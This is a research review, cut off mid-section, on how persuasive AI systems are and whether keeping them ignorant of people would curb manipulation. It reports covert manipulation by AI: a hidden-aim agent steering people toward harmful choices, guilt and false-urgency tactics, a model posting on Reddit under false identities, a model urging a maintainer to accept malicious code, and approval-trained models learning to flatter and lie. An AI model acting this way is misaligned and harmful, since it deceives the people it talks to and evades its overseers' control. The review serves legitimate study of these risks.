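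In the same year, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, extended the test to 476 effects from 70 US survey experiments. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and then they forecast each effect from the differences between the simulated answers. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. But correlation doesn't measure whether the forecasts are the right size, so a model that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1.

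*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports a more demanding test. Six models without web access read the registered plans of economics studies and forecast the size of each effect. Vivalt used only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The table covers 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, with effects measured in standard deviations.

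| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 47 per cent lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the experiments, and on the questions where Vivalt could subtract this variation, the model's error was 62 per cent lower. More capable models tended to do better, though the largest gap was between GPT-5.1 and the rest.

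These are mostly average effects on groups. To tailor a message, a model has to predict how the effect differs from one person to another, and the evidence that models can do this is weaker. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, but lower accuracy for those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, models predicted how far each person's belief had moved after a conversation with a chatbot. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, which means they accounted for roughly 9 to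 25 per cent of the variation.

### Good predictions, poor estimates of effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether skill at predicting people's answers carries over to predicting the effects of attempts to influence them. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries did either one of 11 exercises meant to change their views or behaviour on climate change, or no exercise. Three language models simulated each participant's answers, and Li and Ji compared the models with simple regressions fitted to human data.

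The models' average error was 1.07 times that of the regressions when predicting individuals' answers, but 2.1 times when estimating the effects of the exercises. The two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.10 across countries.

Trying to improve the predictions could make the estimates of effects worse. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of similar people's answers, the models predicted individuals better, but the error in the estimated effect grew in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of people's actions, the error rose from 8 to 44 percentage points. Prompting the models to reason from a psychological theory instead reduced the error in eight of nine comparisons. Choosing between the two prompts by how well they predicted people's answers would therefore have led to worse estimates of effects.

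This is possible because the estimated effect is the difference between two predictions. If a model overestimates everyone's concern about the climate by 20 points, whether or not they did the exercise, the errors cancel and its estimate of the effect is exactly right. If its predictions are accurate for everyone else but 5 points too high for people who did the exercise, it will predict a 5-point effect even if the exercise has none.

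The models also overestimated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations, but only 0.11 among the real participants. A campaign that relied on such a model might change people's minds without changing their habits.

Li and Ji used small models that are now old. They also simulated individuals one by one, while Vivalt asked for the effect directly, so today's best models might do much better on the same experiment. The study shows that accurately predicting people's answers is poor evidence that a model can identify what would change those answers, but it doesn't show that models are unable to forecast effects.

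### How much can personal data add?

Even perfect knowledge of how everyone responds may add little if the same message works best for nearly everyone. Suppose a campaign can send either facts or a story, and the messages move people by these numbers of points:

| | Facts | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | 9 | 5 |
| The other half | 7 | 8 |

Sending facts to everyone moves people by 8 points on average. Sending each person the better message moves them by 8.5, so perfect knowledge is worth half a point. If the campaign guesses each person's type correctly with probability q and always acts on the guess, the average is

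6 + 2.5q

At 80 per cent accuracy this is 8, no better than sending facts to everyone, and below that the tailoring does harm. In this example, better prediction brings more influence only above that threshold, and the gain is small.

In their UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of giving a model personal data. In the first, the model received the participant's initial rating of the issue and written reasons for it. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with the rating, the reasons and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. In the third, the reward model that chose among candidate replies used all this information.

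Personal data added an average of 0.43 points of persuasion across the three methods (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data increased the effect by about 5 per cent. The experiments were large enough to detect a gain this small, so they provide the best available evidence on the question.

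However, the models without personal data could still infer a good deal about people from what they wrote in the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the effect of giving a model personal data beforehand. To measure the effect of everything a model learns about a person, researchers would also have to prevent it from adapting to the conversation, for instance by having it reuse replies it had written to somebody else.

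### Knowing the subject instead of the person

The same experiments suggest that knowing about the subject matters more than knowing about the person. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend on attention to the listener did worse than the plain instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

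By comparing these strategies, the researchers estimated that each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across all the combinations of model, strategy, training and personal data they tested, the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the explainable variation in persuasion. Among models with their developers' own post-training, it explained 75 per cent. These percentages describe differences in persuasion between combinations, not between the people being persuaded.

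The association doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers randomised the strategies, not the claims. Telling a model to use evidence may also make it sound more confident or keep it closer to the point. Deep canvassing uses turns for questions, leaving fewer for arguments of any kind. The researchers also compared only eight strategies, so the correlation of 0.76 between claims and persuasion is uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

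An experiment on conspiracy theories suggests that the number of claims a model makes doesn't fully explain how much it persuades people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people talked with GPT-4o about a theory they were unsure of. Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points when the researchers told the model to argue for it, and by 4.6 points when they also told it to use only accurate information. The average number of relevant, checkable claims per conversation barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0, counting conversations for and against the theories together.

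Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model refused to promote the theory or argued against it. But even when it complied, it had only 64 per cent of its earlier effect. The choice of claims evidently matters as well as their number. To separate the two, researchers could delete claims at random from a model's replies before the person sees them and check whether persuasion falls.

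If facts are an important cause of persuasion, larger models may persuade better mainly because they know more about topics like taxes and hospitals, not because they know more about people. A model can also combine both kinds of knowledge. If it knows that a voter cares for an elderly parent, it can choose facts about social care.

### Studies in which personal data helped

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result in favour of personalisation. In the study, 900 people held ten-minute debates against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than against a human without them. When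 GPT-4 did not have them, the odds were 22 per cent higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the details.

The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without (p = 0.04), but this was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (2026) gives the correct figure as p = 0.07, with an estimated gain in the odds of 49 per cent (interval −3 to +128 per cent). Personal data may have helped a great deal or not at all, so the study doesn't contradict Hackenburg's small effect.

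The design may also have made personal data more useful. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, while Hackenburg's wordiest model made more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation. Choosing an argument that suits the listener should help more when there is room for only one, because a model with room for 25 can include something for everybody. No experiment has tested this by varying reply length and personal data together.

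*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles instead of their demographics. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages had significantly more influence. The outcomes included how persuasive people found a message and how much they were willing to pay or donate. A person can judge an advertisement persuasive without being persuaded by it, so ratings of persuasiveness are weaker evidence than a change in opinion measured against a control group.

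Other studies found less benefit from personalisation. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment in which giving a model up to ten demographic and political facts about the reader made no difference to how persuasive its political messages were. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in only one of two studies. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

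That last result bears on whether accuracy matters, because a system that acts on a wrong guess about a person can lose influence. Better guesses should at least make personalised messages less likely to backfire. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that personalisation can only add to a system's options, so researchers should ask which method works best and by how much. This is true only if the system ignores what it has been told about a person when using it would make the message less persuasive.

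### Longer relationships and personal weaknesses

A short chat about politics may be a poor test of how much personal knowledge can increase influence. Most people have heard the main arguments about immigration, and knowing a stranger's age and party reveals little about that person. A decision to leave a partner or take out a loan may depend much more on circumstances that an adviser would learn over months. A manipulator could also wait until the person was tired, lonely or short of money.

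*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial in which 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships every day. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey about the person, and a third had no personal information. People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of the impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

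When the suggestions were plausible, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted about half a suggestion more on average, although the researchers did not correct this result for the number of comparisons they made. In the first session, both personalised versions made people less inclined to take advice. The version with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the drop, rather than people's dislike of a stranger who knows too much about them. With the survey version, people's willingness to take advice then rose faster than in the group without personalisation.

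These results weaken the idea that a chatbot gains influence over people simply by remembering them, at least over a few days. They don't show what a chatbot could do over months. The chatbots also had no hidden aim, so the results don't show what one could do if it were trying to exploit people.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas and found that chatbots with a hidden aim can push people towards harmful choices. In the emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with a close friend, people switched to a harmful way of coping in 42 per cent of cases after talking to a GPT-4o agent that was secretly steering them, compared with 13 per cent after talking to a neutral one. Both agents had the participant's personality scores, so the difference shows the effect of the hidden aim. The experiment did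 not test whether the manipulative agent would have done worse without the scores.

Personal knowledge could also help a manipulator choose whom to approach. Costello and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated how much people's belief in a conspiracy theory differed depending on whether the AI argued for it or against it. The difference was 39 points among the most easily moved quarter of people and 17.5 points among the least easily moved quarter. People who trusted AI moved further, and frequent users of AI moved less. Age, race and politics were not reliably associated with how far people moved, so a list of voters' demographics would have been little help in finding the easiest targets.

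A scammer with a million addresses can write to the most trusting people first. Better predictions of who those people are would increase the number of victims even if the messages didn't improve. Hackenburg's models could not have benefited in this way. Some of them had information about how much a participant trusted AI, but none could choose whom to persuade.

Meta's live tests showed that improving a recommender's predictions about individuals can change what people do. Researchers could run a comparable test on chatbots by giving them a goal, erasing the memories of a random half of the chatbots every night, and comparing what the two groups' users had done after several months. They could do this safely with a goal that the users had chosen for themselves, such as exercising more.

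## Does the influence measured in experiments reach what people do in ordinary life?

In most experiments on chatbots, people talk to a model because a researcher pays them to, and they give their opinion a few minutes later. To have the same influence in ordinary life, a system has to get the attention of people who aren't being paid. Any change in their opinion also has to affect what they do and last long enough to matter.

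### A contest with champion debaters

In typed conversation, AI is now more persuasive than the best human persuaders researchers have recruited. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

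The human side had good reasons to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
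|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from one experiment, while the others combine all three, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. In the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person and what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

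Without restrictions, the AI answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over them fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This is further evidence that models persuade by supplying a lot of information, but the researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

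Much everyday persuasion happens in text messages and online comments, where few people would read 294 words at a time. An AI's lead over an expert might disappear in shorter messages, but the AI could still hold a million conversations at once, which no team of debaters can do.

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newer models, was consistently the best. This fits the idea that newer models persuade better, but one model's lead is weak evidence of a trend.

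### Signing and giving

People can change their opinion without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 14,779 UK adults talked to a model for about seven minutes. In most of the conversations, the model was instructed to get the person to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or the treatment of pigs, without revealing that aim. The other conversations were about something neutral. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and e-mail address.

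The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second increase was from about 21 per cent to about 40, according to a review by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which is a government body.

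Signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing. People in the first experiment could also raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, which was more tedious than signing. Those who had talked to the persuasive model made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

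The conversations that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a model that could combine all the strategies.

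Correlations across so few conditions are weak evidence, especially as only 7.5 points separated the best strategy from the worst. With about 1,000 people per strategy, each estimate has a margin of error of around 3 points. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among people who had. A model can apparently get people to act on something they already favour without changing their minds. Larger models persuaded better in experiments that measured opinions, so that result may not extend to actions.

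Models can also persuade people to donate money. In the fourth experiment of the contest with experts, people talked about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the model raised an extra 21.3 pence, about three times as much.

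Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reasonably objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. Giving away part of a bonus that arrived minutes ago is easier than setting up a monthly payment, and typing may not suit fundraisers used to working in person. Still, participants gave up real money, which is better evidence of influence than a rating on an opinion scale.

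### Do manipulative tactics add anything?

A model might do all this with honest arguments. To find out what manipulation adds, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided the 10,101 people in their nine studies into three groups. One group read cards with one-sided information. A second talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. A third talked to the same model, also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements.

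In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 8.8 per cent of its replies when it had only the hidden goal, and in 30.3 per cent when it had instructions to manipulate. This increase made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions.

The instructions did help in some cases. They made people more likely to become surer of the investment they already leaned towards, and more likely to switch to the other supplement.

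Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had used these appeals, and more likely to do so when it had made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

Each subject also had two tests of action. The model did significantly better than the cards on two of the six tests: agreeing to sign a policy petition and staking part of a bonus on an investment plan. On the other four, including donating to a campaign group and paying for a trial of a supplement, a conversation with a model was no more effective than a few cards. The cards also argued for one side, so the model may still have had some effect on those four.

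Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most of the other persuasion experiments took place in the UK or the US, and their results may not hold elsewhere.

### What remains after ten months

In the UK experiments that compared models of different sizes, 36 to 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the contest with experts by asking 2,782 people from its first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

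Opinions seem to slip back quickly at first and slowly after that. If 40 per cent of the effect survived each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months:

12.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 points

The one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models, so the comparison is rough. But a small part of the change seems to last, which makes it less likely that people were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

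The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations. About four and a half months later, people received another £1 and the same choice, and those who had talked to the model did not give significantly more.

Some changes in belief last longer than others. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, and the reduction persisted two months later. For an election campaign, though, a conversation in the final week would be much more useful than one in the spring.

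### Getting people to listen

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if they were as persuasive in ordinary life as in experiments, the results should be visible by now. Tadepalli's explanation is that an AI can't make people listen to it, even if it can win the debate.

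Even experiments during real elections don't test whether an AI can get people's attention in ordinary life. Tadepalli describes one in which voters in the US, Canada and Poland talked to an AI about the candidates, with effects several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. But the researchers had arranged the conversations, while advertisements have to work on people who are waiting for something else to start.

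Simon estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating the text costs very little, but the campaign still has to pay to reach people, so it saves only a quarter to a half of the cost.

Few people volunteer to talk about politics with an AI. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to do so. If a conversation moved each of those 73 by 12.9 points and nobody else moved, the average shift among the 8,000 would be 0.12 points.

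In ordinary life, people also hear from the other side, and a rival could point out a speaker's falsehoods. This could matter a good deal, because people in the contest with experts were bad at spotting them. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied. If both sides use equally good models, their efforts may largely cancel out, though Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that own the models could then favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

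The study closest to a test in ordinary life, Kalla's (2026) *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, supports the sceptics. It assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

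| What people experienced | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no question about the policy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

People from the same pool changed their views a lot when they had a conversation about the policy, but hardly at all when the chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring it up. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

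The comparison somewhat exaggerates the open conversation's advantage over the quiet chatbot. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. The quiet chatbot also had unusually few chances to influence people, since most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. A chatbot that quietly favoured a brand of phone or a kind of medicine would have more chances.

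The absence of visible effects is good evidence against very large ones, but not against small ones. If AI moved a national vote by one percentage point, the shift would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that happens during a campaign.

### What the experiments may miss

Linch also suspects that real-world effects are modest, and rates AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and that of an average professional. But Linch argues that experiments may understate what models can do, because researchers have to follow ethical rules that manipulators can ignore.

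On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post their opinions and invite others to change them. OpenAI had GPT-4o write arguments in the style of the forum, and contractors rated them better than about 78 per cent of the human ones. Researchers from Zurich then used GPT-4o to post on the forum without telling its users. It seems to have been better at changing minds than about 98 per cent of the people taking part. Its comments freely used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

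The two percentages measure different things, the quality of an argument and its success, so lying can't explain the whole difference. The Zurich test is still hard to dismiss, because the participants were unpaid and didn't know they were in an experiment. But they had asked for counter-arguments, so the model didn't have to get their attention first.

Effects may also be easier to find outside elections, in cases where someone needs to persuade one employer, for example, rather than a great many voters. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports that state-linked workers used AI to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies, and that extremist groups used it to recruit more people. In one of AISI's own tests, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. AISI notes that these cases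 don't establish how effective the influence is.

A system that already controlled what people see would have less trouble getting their attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a future AI could influence someone through their allies and social media feeds as well as directly, and that avoiding it might be impossible. This is speculation, but recommender systems already choose much of what people see, and in the platforms' live tests they changed what people did without anyone having to agree to a conversation.

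## Would a system kept ignorant of people be less able to manipulate them?

If a good model of people makes an AI system a better manipulator, one remedy is to build systems that never acquire such a model. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged AI safety researchers to work more on this. They were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but much of their argument applies to today's systems.

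### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a system that designs a public transport network. Its developers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the system knows only about transport, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, a design may look good only because its flaws are ones the developers tend to miss. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past exam papers instead of the subject.

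Suppose half of the designs are good, and inspectors approve all of those and a tenth of the bad ones. The share of approved designs that are good is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

If the system learns to produce bad designs that pass inspection 80 per cent of the time, the share of approved designs that are good falls to 56 per cent, even though the inspectors are as careful as before. Their approval is then only weak evidence that a design is good.

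Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A programmer might reverse a sign, for example, so that the system pursues the opposite of its goal. That would do little harm if the goal was to solve puzzles, but could do a great deal if the goal was to satisfy people's preferences, because the system would know what those preferences were. Manipulation is a similar danger. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," so a system that can predict which mistakes people will make would need only a small change to exploit them.

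They propose more practical research on safety methods that don't depend on modelling people, such as ways to contain a system or measure its side effects. They also suggest favouring kinds of AI that are less likely to learn about people by default, such as AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds rather than on human text and video. Developers have mostly done the opposite since then.

Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments are not decisive and admit the approach is difficult. A system that knows nothing about people can't fill the gaps in a vague instruction, so someone has to turn "design a good transport network" into a precise technical problem. It is also hard to keep the system completely ignorant of people, because even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever set it.

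### What human oversight teaches

Garrabrant later debated the idea with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

By then, Garrabrant's main argument was that researchers could enforce a rule against all reasoning about people more easily than a rule against manipulation. Researchers may learn to tell from a system's internal workings whether it is reasoning about physics or about people. Garrabrant thinks they have much less chance of telling honest reasoning about people from reasoning meant to manipulate them.

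Shah agreed that modelling people is close to manipulating them, and that developers should perhaps avoid tasks that require a lot of modelling of people, such as sales and marketing. But Shah argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people supply the feedback. On this view, people could train a system to do physics without teaching it much about themselves.

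Garrabrant persuaded Shah to qualify this. Overseers can judge only a system's answers, or also how it reached them. Feedback on its reasoning probably reveals a lot about the overseers, because there may be no standard of good reasoning independent of human habits. Shah guessed that such feedback would give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a marketing system only about 1 per cent more, because it would already know a great deal. Shah admitted that the tenfold figure was made up.

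Without this feedback, a system that learns to reason by trial and error may reach its answers in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant considered this a different kind of risk from manipulation and was unsure which was worse. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and thought an approach using it was over a hundred times more likely to work than one that avoided modelling people. Shah also expected systems without models of people to be uncompetitive, since learning to reason from people is much easier than learning it from scratch.

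Later evidence partly supports each of them. Models trained on people's approval have learned to flatter and, in simulations, to lie, so human feedback can encourage the behaviour that overseers want to prevent. But the leading general-purpose systems all learned from human text, which supports Shah's doubts about keeping systems ignorant of people.

### Could the system work people out for itself?

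A system may not stay ignorant of people after training. To be useful on new problems, it has to be able to learn subjects its designers left out, including people. If influencing people would help it achieve a goal, it would also have a reason to study them.

Shah thought ignorance would offer reasonable protection from a system somewhat more capable than people, but not from a vastly more capable one. Such a system might seek more resources, discover people while investigating the world, and quickly learn to deceive them. Garrabrant agreed that the approach could only be temporary.

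A recent experiment shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar skill from a few examples. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describes a 13-billion-parameter language model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained entirely on English text from before 1931, which contains nothing about digital computers. The team's announcement, also called *Introducing talkie*, includes a correct solution from a test in which models trained on such text saw some functions in the programming language Python and had 100 attempts at writing each new one.

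Conversations would give a system kept ignorant of people examples of human behaviour, since every reply shows how someone reacted. The system might need a great many conversations to learn to manipulate people skilfully, but a chatbot with millions of users would have them.

A system may also influence people without knowing much about them. In Hackenburg's experiments, models gained more persuasive power from concentrating on facts than from using personal data. A model that knew only science but could write clear English might still persuade people about vaccines or nuclear power.

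### Filtering out a subject

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to remove that subject from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject, scoring at chance level on one version of the test, with no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge. Even a more selective filter, which used a small neural network to check the flagged documents, took less than 1 per cent of the training compute.

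The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had missed. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this, while earlier safeguards, which were added after the main training, typically failed within a few hundred. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that training at that stage often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses an ability without removing it.

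But 300 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run many more at little extra cost.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content out of training data while trying to keep the rest of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared two methods, removing whole documents and replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder. With token replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. With document removal, the equivalent was about a thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and answered one question by stating that "Bone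 cysts are a type of bacteria". It also lost a little of its knowledge of biology.

Here too, fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. For the largest models, this took 13 times as much medical text as restoring it in a normal model that the researchers had trained to forget the subject. But larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because the worry is about large models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. They point out that GPT-2 learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents.

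Supplying the missing information in context is easier than fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models did well. Further training that disrupted how the models processed the subject prevented them from doing so. But none of the defences worked when an attacker combined fine-tuning with relevant passages.

### Why people are harder to filter out than medicine

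None of these experiments removed knowledge of people, which would probably be much harder. Dangerous biology appears in a small share of documents and has its own vocabulary, but nearly every document contains evidence about people because a person wrote it. A thorough filter would have to remove novels, news, history, law and almost every conversation.

It would also be hard to decide which material counts as being about people. When *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested ways to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, its strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and articles on the environment. An equally strict filter for human behaviour might leave little outside mathematics and the natural sciences.

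Even that might not be enough. The model that Sahin and colleagues studied used some of the same components to process mistaken beliefs and computer code. A model trained on code could therefore develop some of what it needs to reason about beliefs, even if its training data contained no stories.

Knowledge of people would also be easier to restore. O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good training data, since the biology dataset they used and its associated tests cost over $200,000 to create. Anyone who wanted to teach a model about people could use novels and internet forums.

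Manipulation also depends on how a model behaves, and removing knowledge may not change that. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models safer. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that removing dangerous knowledge is a different problem from removing harmful social behaviour, because models represent them differently.

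*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows where Concorde was assembled but gives a false answer in certain contexts. Making the model honest would require removing the link between those contexts and lying, not making it forget the fact.

It might be worth trying a narrower filter that removes only scam scripts and records of which messages persuaded which people. This material is specific and found in relatively few places, so it is more like information about dangerous biology than general knowledge of people is. Removing it would not stop a model from learning what people fear or want, but could keep it from learning tested techniques. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes this material, then comparing how well they persuade people.

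Filtering could also make a model harder to control if the model needs to understand a subject to handle it properly. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models could still recognise medical questions, and those trained with placeholders learned to refuse them about twice as often as unfiltered models. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease. By analogy, a model that knew little about people might learn to refuse every request about them, but struggle to tell someone who wants help comforting a friend from someone who wants help exploiting one.

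### Training only on science

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed "STEM AI", a system trained only on science, engineering and mathematics. Such a system could be very valuable. Shah gives the protein model AlphaFold as an example of useful science without a model of people.

A system kept ignorant of people couldn't do many of the things people want from AI, such as teach a child, deal with customers or manage a project. It also couldn't help much with making other AI systems safe, because that often requires reasoning about what people want. It might therefore speed up the development of powerful technology without improving safety to match.

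Scientific papers also contain evidence about people, since their authors argue, cite rivals and try to impress reviewers. A developer could train a system only on proofs, measurements and simulations, but then users couldn't ask it questions in ordinary language.

### Keeping the knowledge in a separate part

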